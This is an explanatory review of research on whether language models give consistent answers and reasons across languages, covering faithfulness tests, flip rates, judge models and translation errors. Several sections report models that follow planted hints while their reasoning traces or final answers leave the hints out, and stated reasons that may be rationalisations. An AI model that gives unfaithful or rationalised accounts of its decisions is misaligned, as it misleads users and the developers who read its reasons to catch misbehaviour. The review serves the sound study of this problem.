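# Are language models' stated reasons consistent across languages?

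## What it means for reasons to agree across languages

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions in dozens of languages and usually give reasons for their answers. People read those reasons to decide whether to trust an answer, and developers read them to catch misbehaviour. Researchers study cross-lingual consistency by asking a model the same question in several languages and comparing the results. Most studies have compared only the answers. A smaller number, nearly all from 2025 and 2026, also compare the reasons, and some of these examine whether the reasons reflect how the model arrived at its answer.

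In one case from *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026), wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend, a recovering addict he has dated for six months, unless she first takes a paternity test. A model condemned the ultimatum when given the story in English but sided with the parents when given a Chinese translation. The paper's analysis suggests that the model prioritized equality in English and loyalty in Chinese.

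Someone who sees only one of the two replies has no way of knowing that the other exists. Even with both replies, it is hard to tell whether the model really weighed the story differently in Chinese or reached each verdict some other way and then wrote a justification to fit.

### Which language, and which reasons

Three languages are involved when a model answers "in Chinese". The input language is the language of the question or case. The reasoning language is the language of the model's reasoning trace, the step-by-step working that many current models write before they answer (also called a chain of thought). The reporting language is the language of an explanation for a reader.

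In an ordinary chat, the question, the model's reasoning and its stated reasons are often in the same language, but these languages can easily differ. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) told eight openly available models to think in the language of the question. Many still thought in English, and two wrote almost none of their reasoning in Korean when instructed in Korean to do so. The reporting language can also differ for more ordinary reasons. For example, a bank's customer may complain in Hindi, while the support team wants to know in English what the problem is and why the system classified it as it did. Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2026) built their study around this arrangement in *Lost in Interpretation*.

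If a researcher compares an English story with English reasoning to a Chinese story with Chinese reasoning, the story language and the reasoning language both change, so a difference in the verdict could come from either. Li and colleagues therefore also tested English stories with Chinese reasoning and Chinese stories with English reasoning. An instruction to think in Chinese still controls only the text the model writes. Li and colleagues do not claim that it directly controls the underlying computation, and it does not.

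A model's stated reasons are whatever it writes to justify a decision. They may be a reasoning trace, a free-text explanation alongside the answer, or evidence quoted word for word from the input. One advantage of quoted evidence is that it stays in the input language whatever the reporting language is, so a researcher can delete the quoted words from the input and see whether the decision changes.

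These forms can disagree within a single reply, even when the language doesn't change. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave 12 models multiple-choice questions with misleading hints attached and collected 10,506 cases in which a model followed the hint. In more than half of them, the final answer text didn't acknowledge the hint's influence, though the trace often did. In 11.8% of cases neither text acknowledged it. A study that compares an English trace with a Hindi explanation may therefore find a difference that isn't due to language, so studies need to compare traces with traces and explanations with explanations.

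### Four outcomes

When a model answers the same question in two languages, its decisions may match or differ, and so may its reasons, which gives four possible outcomes. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (Sun, Mei and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on three sets of questions in seven languages, and its published examples happen to include all four outcomes.

A model's answer and its reasons can both stay the same across languages. When asked whether Britain's Foreign and Commonwealth Office is a European political agency, Claude Opus 4.6 answered no in all seven languages. Each time it took the phrase to mean a body of the European Union or some other pan-European institution, so it ruled out a British ministry. The benchmark's answer is yes, though the model's reading is plausible. Sun and colleagues score how well the steps of two reasoning traces match in content, from 0 to 1. The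 traces for this answer scored 0.756 even though it was marked wrong, higher than the 0.598 average for the same model's correct answers on the benchmark.

A model can give the same answer in two languages but different reasons for it. Asked whether it is safe to wear sandals in snow, a model answered no in both English and Spanish. The English trace covered the properties of sandals, then the conditions that snow implies, and then whether thick socks would help. The Spanish trace listed the dangers and then compared sandals with winter boots. The step-matching score for the two traces was 0.338.

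The reasons can stay the same while the decision changes. Claude Opus 4.6 had to compare the yearly premiums on two kinds of life insurance policy worth $15,000. In English, Spanish and Chinese, it found the difference between the two premium rates per $1,000 of cover, multiplied it by 15 and chose the nearest option. But the question gave no rates, and the model assumed different ones in each language. It used $26.47 and $24.44 in English, for example, and $25.04 and $22.86 in Spanish. It chose a different option in each language, and all three were wrong.

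The answer and the reason can also both change, as in the paternity case. When asked whether a lifeboat can rescue people in the Hooke Sea, DeepSeek-V3.2 said yes in Arabic, English and Vietnamese and no in Spanish, Hindi, Russian and Chinese. In the traces that ended in yes, the model treated the sea as an ordinary one, while in those that ended in no, it noted that the sea is fictional, or a play on words, and has nobody in it to rescue.

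Which category a case falls into depends on how finely one distinguishes between reasons. Many readers would say that the English and Spanish answers about sandals give the same reason, which is that feet get cold and sandals slip. The insurance traces use the same method but different premises, so a stricter reader would classify that case as "both different". Two studies can therefore report very different rates of agreement without contradicting each other.

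### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) drew the distinction that most of this work relies on. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the decision. It can be either one without the other. In the paper's example, a judge reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual reasons. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to give that judge.

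They also argued that people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, since anyone who knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Asking readers measures plausibility instead. Bilingual readers are the natural judges for work across languages, and they can settle whether two sets of reasons match, but not whether either set is true of the model.

The early evidence that models can have one of the two properties without the other came from English. Turpin and colleagues (2023) planted cues in prompts, such as a suggested answer or a run of worked examples in which the right option was always (A). The cues influenced the models' answers, but the written reasoning did not mention them. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut reasoning traces short and inserted mistakes. The trace changed the final answer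 less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, and more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems. Both studies used models that are now several generations old. Chen and colleagues (2025) repeated the planted-cue test on models trained to reason at length. When a cue influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 open-weight models with the same six types of hint and found acknowledgement rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. Such rates depend partly on the scoring method. When Young applied three classification methods to the same responses, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

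Researchers also disagree about whether a trace that omits the hint is unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test wrongly counts incomplete accounts as unfaithful. A short text cannot list everything that went into a decision, so it may leave out the hint and still be accurate in what it includes. To check, they sampled many traces per question instead of one. When the hint was the supposed opinion of a Stanford professor, the chance that at least one of 16 traces mentioned it was close to 90% for one small model and under 50% for two others. When the hint was in metadata or in small black squares beside an option, extra traces made little difference.

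The objection explains some of the omissions but leaves many unexplained. A person who reads only one trace will also probably miss a factor that appears in just one of 16. But the finding does complicate comparisons between languages, because if a model mentions a factor in only some of its English traces, a single English trace and a single Hindi trace may differ on that factor by chance.

### What agreement and disagreement can show

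One way to test a model's stated reasons is to ask the same question in two languages and check whether the reasons match. Jacovi and Goldberg set out the assumption behind tests of this kind: a model that makes similar decisions on similar inputs is reasoning in a similar way. Under this assumption, an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives different accounts of two cases in which both the inputs and the decisions are alike. They say that researchers already rely on the assumption, but they don't vouch for it. They also note that it is better at disproving faithfulness than at proving it, because one clear counterexample is enough to disprove it, while a proof would need an enormous number of cases.

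It is unclear what counts as "similar" across languages. A bilingual person would see the English and Chinese versions of the paternity story as the same case, but the model receives different strings of symbols, and whether it processes them alike is one of the questions at issue.

| | The reasons match | The reasons differ |
|---|---|---|
| **The model computes the answer alike in both languages** | Both accounts may be faithful, or both may repeat one rationalisation | At least one account is incomplete or unfaithful |
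| **The model computes the answer differently** | At least one account is incomplete or unfaithful | Both accounts may be faithful, or neither |

Comparing the reasons a model states in two languages shows which column a case is in, but not which row. In either column, depending on the row, both accounts may be faithful or at least one must not be fully faithful.

Reasons that match across languages can still be misleading. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that consistent outputs are necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, because the part of a model that produces the answer and the part that produces the explanation might not share parameters. A model could have one stock justification for a familiar answer and write it in whatever language the user prefers. Reasoning traces in different languages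 can also match by leaving out the same thing. Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *The Reliance Hypothesis* that earlier work in several languages by Onyame and colleagues (2026) found that nearly all reasoning traces failed to mention adversarial hints planted in the prompts.

Resck and colleagues argue that when a model answers knowledge questions, it can often recall the answer in English but has to rely more on its written reasoning in Yoruba, a language with far less text to learn from. On this account, even if the two traces were perfect translations of each other, the Yoruba trace would have contributed to the answer in a way the English trace had not. The same words would therefore be a better guide to how the model reached its answer in Yoruba than in English.

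Matching reasons across languages support a claim of faithfulness only when there is separate evidence from each language. A researcher can corrupt the trace or delete the evidence it quotes and see whether the answer changes, or plant a hint and see whether the trace mentions it. One test is not enough, because Parcalabescu and Frank got different results when they ran the existing tests on the same models and data, and Zaman and Srivastava found that many traces that fail the hint test pass others. Lanham and colleagues also point out that a trace can influence the answer and still misrepresent how the model reached it, so passing a test does not fully establish faithfulness.

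A model's stated reasons can differ between two languages even when both accounts are faithful. The model may compute differently in each language, or there may be several good ways to write up the same solution. Sun and colleagues show a Hindi and a Russian trace for a problem about a compressed gas. Both apply Boyle's law, convert the units and reach 3.38 atmospheres, but they score only 0.269 for matching steps because one lists the given data separately and the other includes them in the formulas.

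The questions may also differ between languages. When Li and colleagues had a model translate English dilemmas into natural, colloquial Chinese, a man who had been watching YouTube clips about a meat smoker became a man browsing the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu. The translation kept the moral problem but changed some of the content. Some variation would also appear without any change of language, so it is important to have a same-language control. This control compares two answers in one language, to a paraphrased or repeated prompt, to show how much variation to expect when the language stays the same.

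To conclude that differing reasons are unfaithful, a researcher has to rule out translation and ordinary variation as causes, then show that the model computed the answer in much the same way in both languages. The last step is the hardest. Exchanging traces between languages helps a little, as does measuring the model's internal activity, though such measurements can also mislead. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) cites an internal method that later work found was picking up features unrelated to what the model knew, and suggests that a robust measurement may need internal and external tests together.

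A change in a model's decision is stronger evidence than a change in its stated reasons. *The Probabilities Also Matter*, which is in part a reply to Parcalabescu and Frank, argues that if altering the input changes the output, the model depends on what was altered. By that argument, something in the move from English to Chinese affects the model's verdict in the paternity case. An explanation that cites only the parents' conduct leaves this out, much as the reasoning in Turpin and colleagues' experiments left out the suggested answer.

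The omission does not make the cited reasons false. Using Chinese may have made family loyalty more prominent, and loyalty may then have determined the verdict. Zaman and Srivastava found a similar effect in English, where hints that a trace never mentioned still influenced the answer partly through the trace. Showing that the Chinese defence of the parents was a rationalisation would require evidence that loyalty did not determine the verdict, such as the model still siding with the parents after every consideration of loyalty had been removed from the story and the reasoning.

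## Whether translated questions get the same decision

Researchers have counted how often models' verdicts change between languages when they answer factual questions, grade other models' answers, or judge safety, urgency and political balance. The figures range from about one item in ten to nearly all of them, partly because the studies measure different things.

### Two ways of counting

The flip rate is the share of items whose verdict changes when only the language changes. If a model prefers answer A to answer B in English and B to A in Chinese, that item has flipped. The measure doesn't require an answer key, so it also works for questions that have no agreed answer.

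For questions with a right answer, many researchers use an overlap measure instead. They divide the number of questions the model gets right in both languages by the number it gets right in at least one. Suppose a model gets 80 questions right in English, 60 in Swahili and 55 in both. It gets 80 + 60 − 55 = 85 questions right in at least one language, so the overlap is 55/85, or about 0.65.

Much of the shortfall here comes from lower accuracy in Swahili. Even if the model also got right in English every question it got right in Swahili, the score would be only 60/80 = 0.75. If success in one language were independent of success in the other, about 48 questions would be right in both and the score would be 48/92 = 0.52. The measure therefore mixes inconsistency with lower ability, and a score of 0.65 is hard to interpret without the accuracy in each language.

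Counting the changes in each direction separately shows how many the accuracy gap requires. In the example, the model answers 25 questions correctly only in English and 5 only in Swahili, a gap of 20. If it were merely worse at Swahili, it would lose 20 correct answers and gain none. The gap doesn't require the other ten changes, five in each direction.

The model answered the remaining 15 questions wrong in both languages, and the overlap measure leaves them out. For each, it may have given the same wrong answer twice or two different ones, so the flip rate for its answers could be anywhere from 30% to 45%.

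Zhao and colleagues applied the overlap measure to reasoning models on translated exam questions and found higher scores for pairs of Indo-European languages, such as English and German, than for mixed pairs. They take this as a sign that models reason similarly in related languages. But several of those languages also have the most training text, so the models' accuracies in them are high and close together, which raises the maximum possible score. The score doesn't depend only on ability, though, since a 70-billion-parameter model based on Llama was generally more accurate than a 32-billion-parameter model based on Qwen but gave less consistent answers across languages.

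### Factual questions

The overlap measure gives no credit when a model names the same wrong city in two languages, although this is also consistent. *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* (Qi, Fernández and Bisazza, 2023) proposed RankC, a measure that does give credit for such answers. For a prompt such as "Steve Jobs worked for", the model ranks about ten candidates by probability in each language. For every *j* from 1 to the number of candidates *N*, RankC takes the share of candidates that the two top-*j* lists have in common. It then averages these shares with weights proportional to e^(*N*−*j*), so with ten candidates the top-1 share gets 63% of the weight and the top-2 share gets 23%. If the two rankings differ only in the order of the first two candidates, the score is 0.37.

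The 2023 results were poor. BLOOM-3b, an open multilingual model, had an average RankC of 25% over pairs of 17 languages, while two random rankings of ten candidates would score about 16%. Within the BLOOM family, a fivefold increase in size raised average accuracy from 21% to 26% but RankC by only about two points. A model that is very weak in Greek will rank Greek candidates almost at random and score badly for that reason, even though Qi and colleagues present RankC as independent of accuracy and it does give credit for shared errors.

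Newer open models do modestly better. *PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) tested two 7-billion-parameter models on multiple-choice facts in 12 languages. RankC was 57.3% for OLMo 2, trained mostly on English, and 62.4% for the more multilingual Qwen 2.5. These scores are far higher than BLOOM's partly because there are only four options to rank, so random rankings already score about 38%. On a version of the 2023 question set, OLMo 2 scored 37.0% and Qwen 2.5 scored 43.6%.

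von Rad and colleagues also counted the facts that a model got right in all 12 languages: 1.7% for OLMo and 5.3% for Qwen. This is a severe test. Qwen's accuracy was 54% in the better-resourced languages and 42% in the others, so its score could hardly have exceeded 42%. With unrelated errors in each language, it would have been well under 0.1%. The model's knowledge therefore carries over between languages to some extent, but a fact it gets right in one language is far from safe in the other eleven.

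A model can also accept statements more readily in one language than in another, and accuracy can hide this. *SWORD* (Park, Kang and colleagues, 2026) took 500 facts from the database Wikidata, made false versions by swapping in other people, places or things, and asked five models to mark each statement true or false in eight languages. Llama 3.1 8B accepted 88% of the true statements in Korean and 85% in German, so a test with only true statements would have shown almost no gap. But it also accepted about 70% of one type of plausible falsehood in Korean, against 42% in German. Qwen3 8B accepted fewer true statements in Korean (40%) than in English (61%), but was better at rejecting false ones. Both models seem to apply a different threshold for accepting statements in Korean, which is a different problem from lacking the facts.

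When a question has more than one good answer, the language may affect which one the model picks. Manev (2026), in *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, sampled answers repeatedly from four open models in six languages and measured the distance between the languages' answer distributions, where 0 means identical. Distances were largest for people's occupations (0.41) and cities of origin (0.40) and smallest for capitals (0.13). These differences aren't necessarily errors, since someone with two professions or two nationalities can be described correctly in two ways. Two batches of answers in the same language would also differ somewhat, especially for a loose category like occupation.

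When Manev told one of the models, in English, to answer as someone from the target culture, its answers usually moved towards those it gave in that culture's language. Evidently the model could give either answer in English, and the language of the question influenced which one it gave.

Larger closed models also have gaps between languages. *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance* (Piratla, Jain and colleagues, 2025) used ECLeKTic, a set of questions based on Wikipedia pages that exist in only one language. GPT-5 was right in both the original language and a translation 50.9% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 51.3%. Questions that a model gets wrong in both languages also lower this score, so it doesn't show that half the answers were inconsistent.

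### Judgements

Developers often use one language model to grade the answers of another. In *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, Yin (2026) tested four models as judges: GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Yin used LLMBar, a set of 419 instructions, each with two candidate answers and a label for the better one. A model translated everything into Chinese and into a mixture of Chinese and English, and Yin then showed the judges each pair of answers in both orders.

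Flip rates relative to English were 11.1% to 14.4% for the full Chinese versions and 10.7% to 12.9% for the mixed versions. All four judges were most accurate in English. For Claude Haiku 4.5, switching to Chinese changed whether the verdict was correct in 14.1% of comparisons, while accuracy fell by 4.5 percentage points. This implies that about 9.3% of verdicts went from right to wrong and 4.8% from wrong to right, so about two thirds of the changes cancelled out.

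When Yin asked the judges to compare a good English answer with its Chinese translation, they rated the two as tied between 82% and 98% of the time. In the remaining cases they chose the Chinese version more often, so they didn't simply favour English text.

In *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, Han and Kim (2026) changed the language of the grading rules instead. They wrote 12 criteria for conversations in which a helper supports someone in distress, and gave six inexpensive models each criterion in Korean and in English. Each criterion had four forms: a plain requirement, a negated version with the same meaning, a requirement with a condition, and an equivalent one with an exception. Switching the rule's language changed the verdict in 10.8% of cases for plain requirements and in 15.0% to 15.7% for the other three forms. Rates for individual models ranged from 7.9% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 to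 20.9% for GPT-5.4 nano.

In one of their cases, a negated Korean rule required that the counsellor "does not finish the final turn without summarizing". Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly wrote that the counsellor had summarized the conversation, but then marked the rule as violated. It marked the rule as met with the two English versions and the plain Korean one. The model's stated evidence was accurate, but it applied the negated rule backwards, so someone comparing only its descriptions of the conversation would have missed the error.

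Raw agreement can overstate a judge's consistency when nearly all its verdicts are the same. If a judge randomly calls 98% of responses safe in each language, its verdicts in two languages will match about 96% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance agreement, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning no more than chance. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) reports both measures for six judges and six languages. When Command-A judged the safety of responses about regulated advice and automated decisions, its verdicts matched across languages 98.7% of the time, yet alpha was only 0.09. Agreement was generally more reliable for violence and other overt harms, where Llama 3.3, for instance, reached an alpha of 0.79 on safety.

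Alpha can also be unstable when one verdict is very rare, because its value then depends on a few cases. The low figure for Command-A shows that the 98.7% is weak evidence of reliability, but it doesn't show that the judge was guessing.

Political neutrality has no simple right answer, so in *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) measured each model against its own writing. They asked 11 models to write supportive, opposing and neutral passages on 14 topics in 16 languages. For each combination of model, language and topic, they trained a simple classifier to separate the supportive passages from the opposing ones, then recorded where the neutral passages fell between the two. A neutral passage that falls nearer the supportive side in Greek than in English indicates a shift in what the model writes as neutral.

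Language was related to 62% of the systematic variation in that neutral point, and the choice of model to 12%. Hardly any of this variation came from languages leaning the same way on every topic. A language that moved the neutral point one way on democracy might move it the other way on gender, so no language was consistently more conservative. The models also shifted in similar ways, and the average of ten models predicted the pattern of the eleventh with a correlation of 0.61.

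But all 11 models received the same translated prompts. If a Greek phrase was slightly more favourable than its English counterpart, every model's decisions would have shifted in the same direction. Amayuelas and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't separate the effect of a language from the effect of how they worded the prompts in that language.

### Whether the translation changed the question

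When a model rates a message and its translation differently, the translation is a less likely cause if bilingual readers give both the same rating. Ticona and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios*, tried this check with 100 short emergency messages, machine-translated into 29 languages. A small model, Llama 3.2 1B, rated each on a six-step scale from "not urgent" to "critical". It rated a major gas leak in a residential area critical in English and Indonesian, high in Spanish, medium in Chinese, low in Marathi and not urgent in Amharic.

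Two native speakers each of Spanish, Greek, Bengali and Hindi also rated the messages. Ticona and Anastasopoulos conclude that people stayed consistent across languages while the model did not. The human ratings had a similar overall spread in every language, but the evidence for individual messages is less clear. The figures the paper quotes for people match the more scattered of its two published matrices, in which 28.6% of messages rated critical in English were rated not urgent in translation. Different people rated the English and translated versions of each message, so some of that scatter may be ordinary disagreement between raters.

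The published translations suggest that both explanations are partly right. The Chinese version of the gas leak uses a word for the atmosphere instead of one for fuel gas, which could well make the leak seem less urgent. But the Marathi version keeps the major leak, the residential area and the urgent need for teams, and the model still rated it low. Llama 3.2 doesn't officially support Marathi or Amharic, so these results may reflect a small model's limits more than a general trait of language models.

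Translation errors can create a large gap in scores between languages, even when professionals did the translating. MGSM is a set of 250 school maths problems that professional translators put into ten languages. On the original version, GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) attributes most of this gap to scoring and translation errors. The scoring program misread French number formats, such as 2.000 for two thousand, and fixing this recovered about 10 points. Correcting the questions recovered another 8.4. Together, these changes reduced the gap from 17.6 points to 1.2, or three questions.

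Some translation errors reversed the meaning of the question. A question about how many girls were not in the girl scouts became, in German, a question about how many were. A model that reads both versions correctly should give different answers, which would lower its consistency score.

The correction method probably slightly understates the remaining gap. Peter and colleagues looked for translations that most strong models failed, retranslated them, and then retranslated again or reworded any that models still failed. This finds bad translations, but it can also remove questions that were merely harder in that language. Some smaller models still had large gaps on the corrected set. GPT OSS 20B, for example, scored 99.6% in English and 81.2% in Swahili.

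*Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) examined five English benchmarks that DeepL had machine-translated into 20 European languages. Translation errors were associated with a drop in accuracy of about 6 to 8 percentage points, after controlling for whether the model could answer the English question and for faults in the English itself. Models flagged the errors imperfectly. On a sample of 225 items that professional linguists had marked, the best model's agreement with the linguists was 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

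A common and cheaper safeguard is back-translation, in which a second translator translates the text back into the original language and someone compares the two versions. It catches reversed meanings and missing sentences, but not every shift in meaning. In one question that Thellmann and colleagues describe, the English option "Wrong", a moral judgement, became "Faux" in French, which reads in that context as a judgement of fact. "Faux" can be translated back as "wrong", so the comparison could miss the change.

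Han and Kim used back-translation to check their rules. They also kept the conversation the same in each comparison, so a mistranslated conversation could not explain why the verdict changed with the rule. The rules were still translations, though. A Claude model drafted them in both languages, two models back-translated them, and Claude compared the results, but no person checked them. Yin ran a mechanical check for missing text and changed numbers. Flip rates were still 9.1% to 13.8% without the 19 items it flagged, but such a check can't detect subtle changes in meaning.

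Questions written originally in each language avoid translation errors but have no second version to compare. ECLeKTic offers a compromise, with questions that are based on a page in one of 12 languages and then translated, so the original is not always in English. This matters because common fact collections cover some regions better than others, and Qi and colleagues point out that facts about less well-covered regions are less likely to appear in benchmarks at all. They also cite an earlier finding that the best language for questions about a country is often not that country's own.

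Even a perfect translation can leave a question tied to one culture. Global MMLU extends MMLU, a large set of English exam questions, to many languages, but a question about American law is still about American law when it is translated into Bengali. The answer should stay the same, though the model may have seen the relevant facts mostly in English. Questions that don't name a country are harder to score. Someone who asks in German about the legal drinking age may reasonably expect a different answer from someone who asks in English, so changing the answer could be the better behaviour.

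### How much is ordinary variation

A same-language control shows roughly how much verdicts change even without translation. Yin swapped the order of the two answers, and Han and Kim reworded each rule without changing its meaning.

| | Verdicts that change with the language | Verdicts that change within English |
|---|---|---|
| Yin, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.2% (English to Chinese) | 13.6% (answers in the other order) |
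| Yin, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 11.1% (English to Chinese) | 9.3% (answers in the other order) |
| Han and Kim, plain and negated rules | 10.8% for plain rules, at least 15.0% for negated | 12.1% (plain to negated) |
| Han and Kim, rules with a condition or exception | 15.0% to 15.7% | 11.0% (condition to exception) |

On these figures, changing the language changes verdicts about as often as changing the order or wording does, and up to about five percentage points more often for the more complicated rules. The controls are imperfect because judges are known to be sensitive to the order of answers and language models find negation hard, so both controls set a high baseline. But a flip rate of 14% clearly doesn't mean that language itself changes 14% of verdicts.

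The other studies also suggest that wording can matter more than language. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that judges often agreed less across English paraphrases than across translations on whether a response refused, warned or explained itself. Some of their paraphrases deliberately made an endorsement stronger or weaker, which could justify a new verdict. In the political study, 88% of the variation was between differently worded prompts on the same topic in the same language. Language accounted for about 7.5%, so its effect is clear in averages but hard to see in any single passage.

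Repeating the same prompt produces less variation than rewording it. When Han and Kim ran requests three times, five of the six models had chance-corrected agreement of 0.85 or higher, and the sixth had 0.74. Random sampling therefore explains some of the flips in that study, but probably not most of them.

Sampling seems to matter more for factual recall. Piratla and colleagues collected ten answers per question in each language and compared the pooled results. About 90% of ECLeKTic questions, and 95% of a set of multiple-choice questions, showed no clear difference between languages. This suggests that a lasting difference affects only about 5% to 10% of questions, at least for languages with plenty of training text. These figures don't measure how many inconsistencies are noise, because they include questions on which the model's answers agreed from the start.

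Turning off random sampling doesn't solve the problem, because a study that takes one answer per language this way, as Yin did, may record a stable difference that reflects only the model's uncertainty. When asked when the organisation Kreeda Bharti was founded, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 1986 every time with randomness set to zero. At the normal setting, its answers varied but averaged 1991.7, close to the correct year, 1992.

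Piratla and colleagues found that answers vary more when a question is not in the language of its source, so a user who asks once in Hebrew about a fact recorded in Hindi is more likely to get a wrong year than one who asks in Hindi. If the model also gives a confident reason for that year, the reason omits that the model might have answered differently on another try in the same language.

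## Comparing the reasons when the answers agree

A model can answer a question correctly in two languages but give different reasons in each. Counting how often the answer changes can't detect this, so Sun and colleagues excluded wrong answers and measured how closely the reasoning traces matched for pairs of correct answers.

Six models received 500 questions from each of three benchmarks. MMLU-ProX has multiple-choice academic questions, StrategyQA has yes-or-no general-knowledge questions, and SciBench has university-level science problems. The models were Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-OSS-120B and two sizes of Qwen3. They received each question in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian, Spanish and Vietnamese. The prompt included an instruction to write numbered steps in the language of the question, so the input language and the reasoning language always changed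 together.

A language model then judged whether the trace behind each correct answer was valid, and one invalid trace in any language removed the question from all of them. Between 268 and 451 of the 500 questions remained, depending on the model and the benchmark. This filter keeps most invalid reasoning out of the comparison, but it also leaves an easier set of questions, especially for the weaker models.

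### From two traces to three scores

A script splits each trace at its step headings, which the models wrote in English ("Step 1:") even when everything else was in Hindi or Chinese. It then splits each step into sentences. The script therefore finds steps the same way in all seven languages, though how much goes into one step still depends on the model.

Next, a multilingual encoder called LaBSE turns each sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine of the angle between two lists measures how alike they are, with 1 for lists that point the same way. Unrelated sentences score higher than the ideal of about 0, and how much higher depends on the language pair. For Claude Opus 4.6 on StrategyQA, the average for unrelated sentences ranged from 0.157 to 0.381 across language pairs.

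Sun and colleagues correct for this by calibrating each language pair separately. The floor is the average cosine between sentences from different questions. The ceiling comes from sentences paired with their own machine translations, and is the 90th percentile of those cosines, so that a few very literal translations don't set it. The calibrated similarity is

(cosine − floor) / (ceiling − floor),

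with anything below 0 or above 1 cut off. If the ceiling is 0.95, a raw cosine of 0.60 becomes 0.56 in the language pair with the lowest floor and 0.38 in the one with the highest.

To compare two steps, the program finds each sentence's best match in the other step and averages the match scores separately for each step. It then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages, which is low if either of them is low. A short step that covers only part of a long one therefore scores poorly.

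Suppose that an English and a Spanish trace have three steps each, with these similarities:

| | Spanish step 1 | Spanish step 2 | Spanish step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **English step 1** | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| **English step 2** | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| **English step 3** | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The score for step content, *S*, again uses best matches. The English steps' best matches score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and the Spanish steps' score 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8. Both sets average 0.7, so their harmonic mean, *S*, is also 0.7. Every step gets a match, however poor, so the third English step adds 0.4 even if nothing in the Spanish trace corresponds to it.

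*S* doesn't depend on the order of the matching steps, so a separate score, *τ* (tau), measures order. English steps 1, 2 and 3 match Spanish steps 1, 3 and 2, respectively. Two of the three pairs of English steps keep their order in Spanish and one reverses it, which gives a simple order score of (2 − 1)/3 = 1/3. The score runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for a complete reversal.

The paper uses a softened version that lets each step match several others in part. It cubes the similarities and turns each row into shares. The third English step then belongs 1% to the first Spanish step, 70% to the second and 29% to the third. Where two English steps match the same Spanish step, the program counts the pair as tied, neither in the same order nor reversed. It repeats the calculation from Spanish to English and averages the results. In this example the softened score is about 0.45, higher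 than 1/3 because the reversal depends on a weak match.

The last score, *H*, follows the common practice of comparing whole responses. The encoder BGE-M3 turns each complete trace into one list of numbers, and *H* is the cosine between the two lists. Sun and colleagues didn't use LaBSE here because it reads at most 256 tokens (word fragments) and would have cut many traces short.

They tried out the scores on a question about whether Aristotle could have used a laptop, altering the Chinese trace in known ways:

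| Chinese trace | *S* | *τ* | *H* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translation of the English | 0.827 | 0.960 | 0.851 |
| Same steps in reverse order | 0.857 | −0.964 | 0.834 |
| One step left out | 0.746 | 0.884 | 0.848 |
| Same content, divided unevenly into steps | 0.631 | 0.839 | 0.825 |
| Dates replaced by general historical claims | 0.366 | 0.643 | 0.779 |
| Reasoning about an unrelated subject | 0.035 | 0.495 | 0.346 |

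Removing a step or reversing the order of the whole argument barely changes *H*. But *S* has flaws too. A direct translation scores 0.827 rather than 1, and dividing the same content differently lowers the score by about 0.2.

### What the scores showed

Sun and colleagues report averages for 18 combinations of model and benchmark. *S* ranged from 0.502 to 0.629, *τ* from 0.307 to 0.470 and *H* from 0.770 to 0.857. *S* uses calibrated similarities, whereas *H* is a raw cosine, which was 0.346 even for the unrelated trace above. Because the scales differ, an *H* of 0.8 and an *S* of 0.55 don't by themselves show that whole-text comparison exaggerates agreement.

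Comparing ranks avoids this problem. Within each language pair, Sun and colleagues took the quarter of trace pairs with the highest *H* and found that between 52.1% and 67.3% of them were not in the top quarter for *S*. If the two scores were unrelated, the figure would be 75%, so whole-text similarity carries some information about the steps, but not much. Between 7.5% and 17.1% of the high-*H* pairs were in the bottom quarter for *S*, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

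One such pair comes from a question about why seeds lie dormant. The model chose option J in both English and Chinese, and the two traces had an *H* of 0.857 but an *S* of only 0.384. In English, the model gave a brief definition and went straight to the options. In Chinese, it first explained how temperature, light, water and other signals end dormancy, which a student who read only the English would miss. A developer who compared only the whole texts would probably count this pair as close agreement.

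Related languages didn't reliably produce more similar traces. On SciBench, English and Spanish had the highest *S* of any language pair for Claude Opus 4.6, at 0.669. On StrategyQA they scored 0.602, below Arabic and Chinese at 0.618. The rankings of language pairs on the two benchmarks were barely correlated (0.11). Small differences between pairs mean little, though, because calibration aligns only the two ends of the scale.

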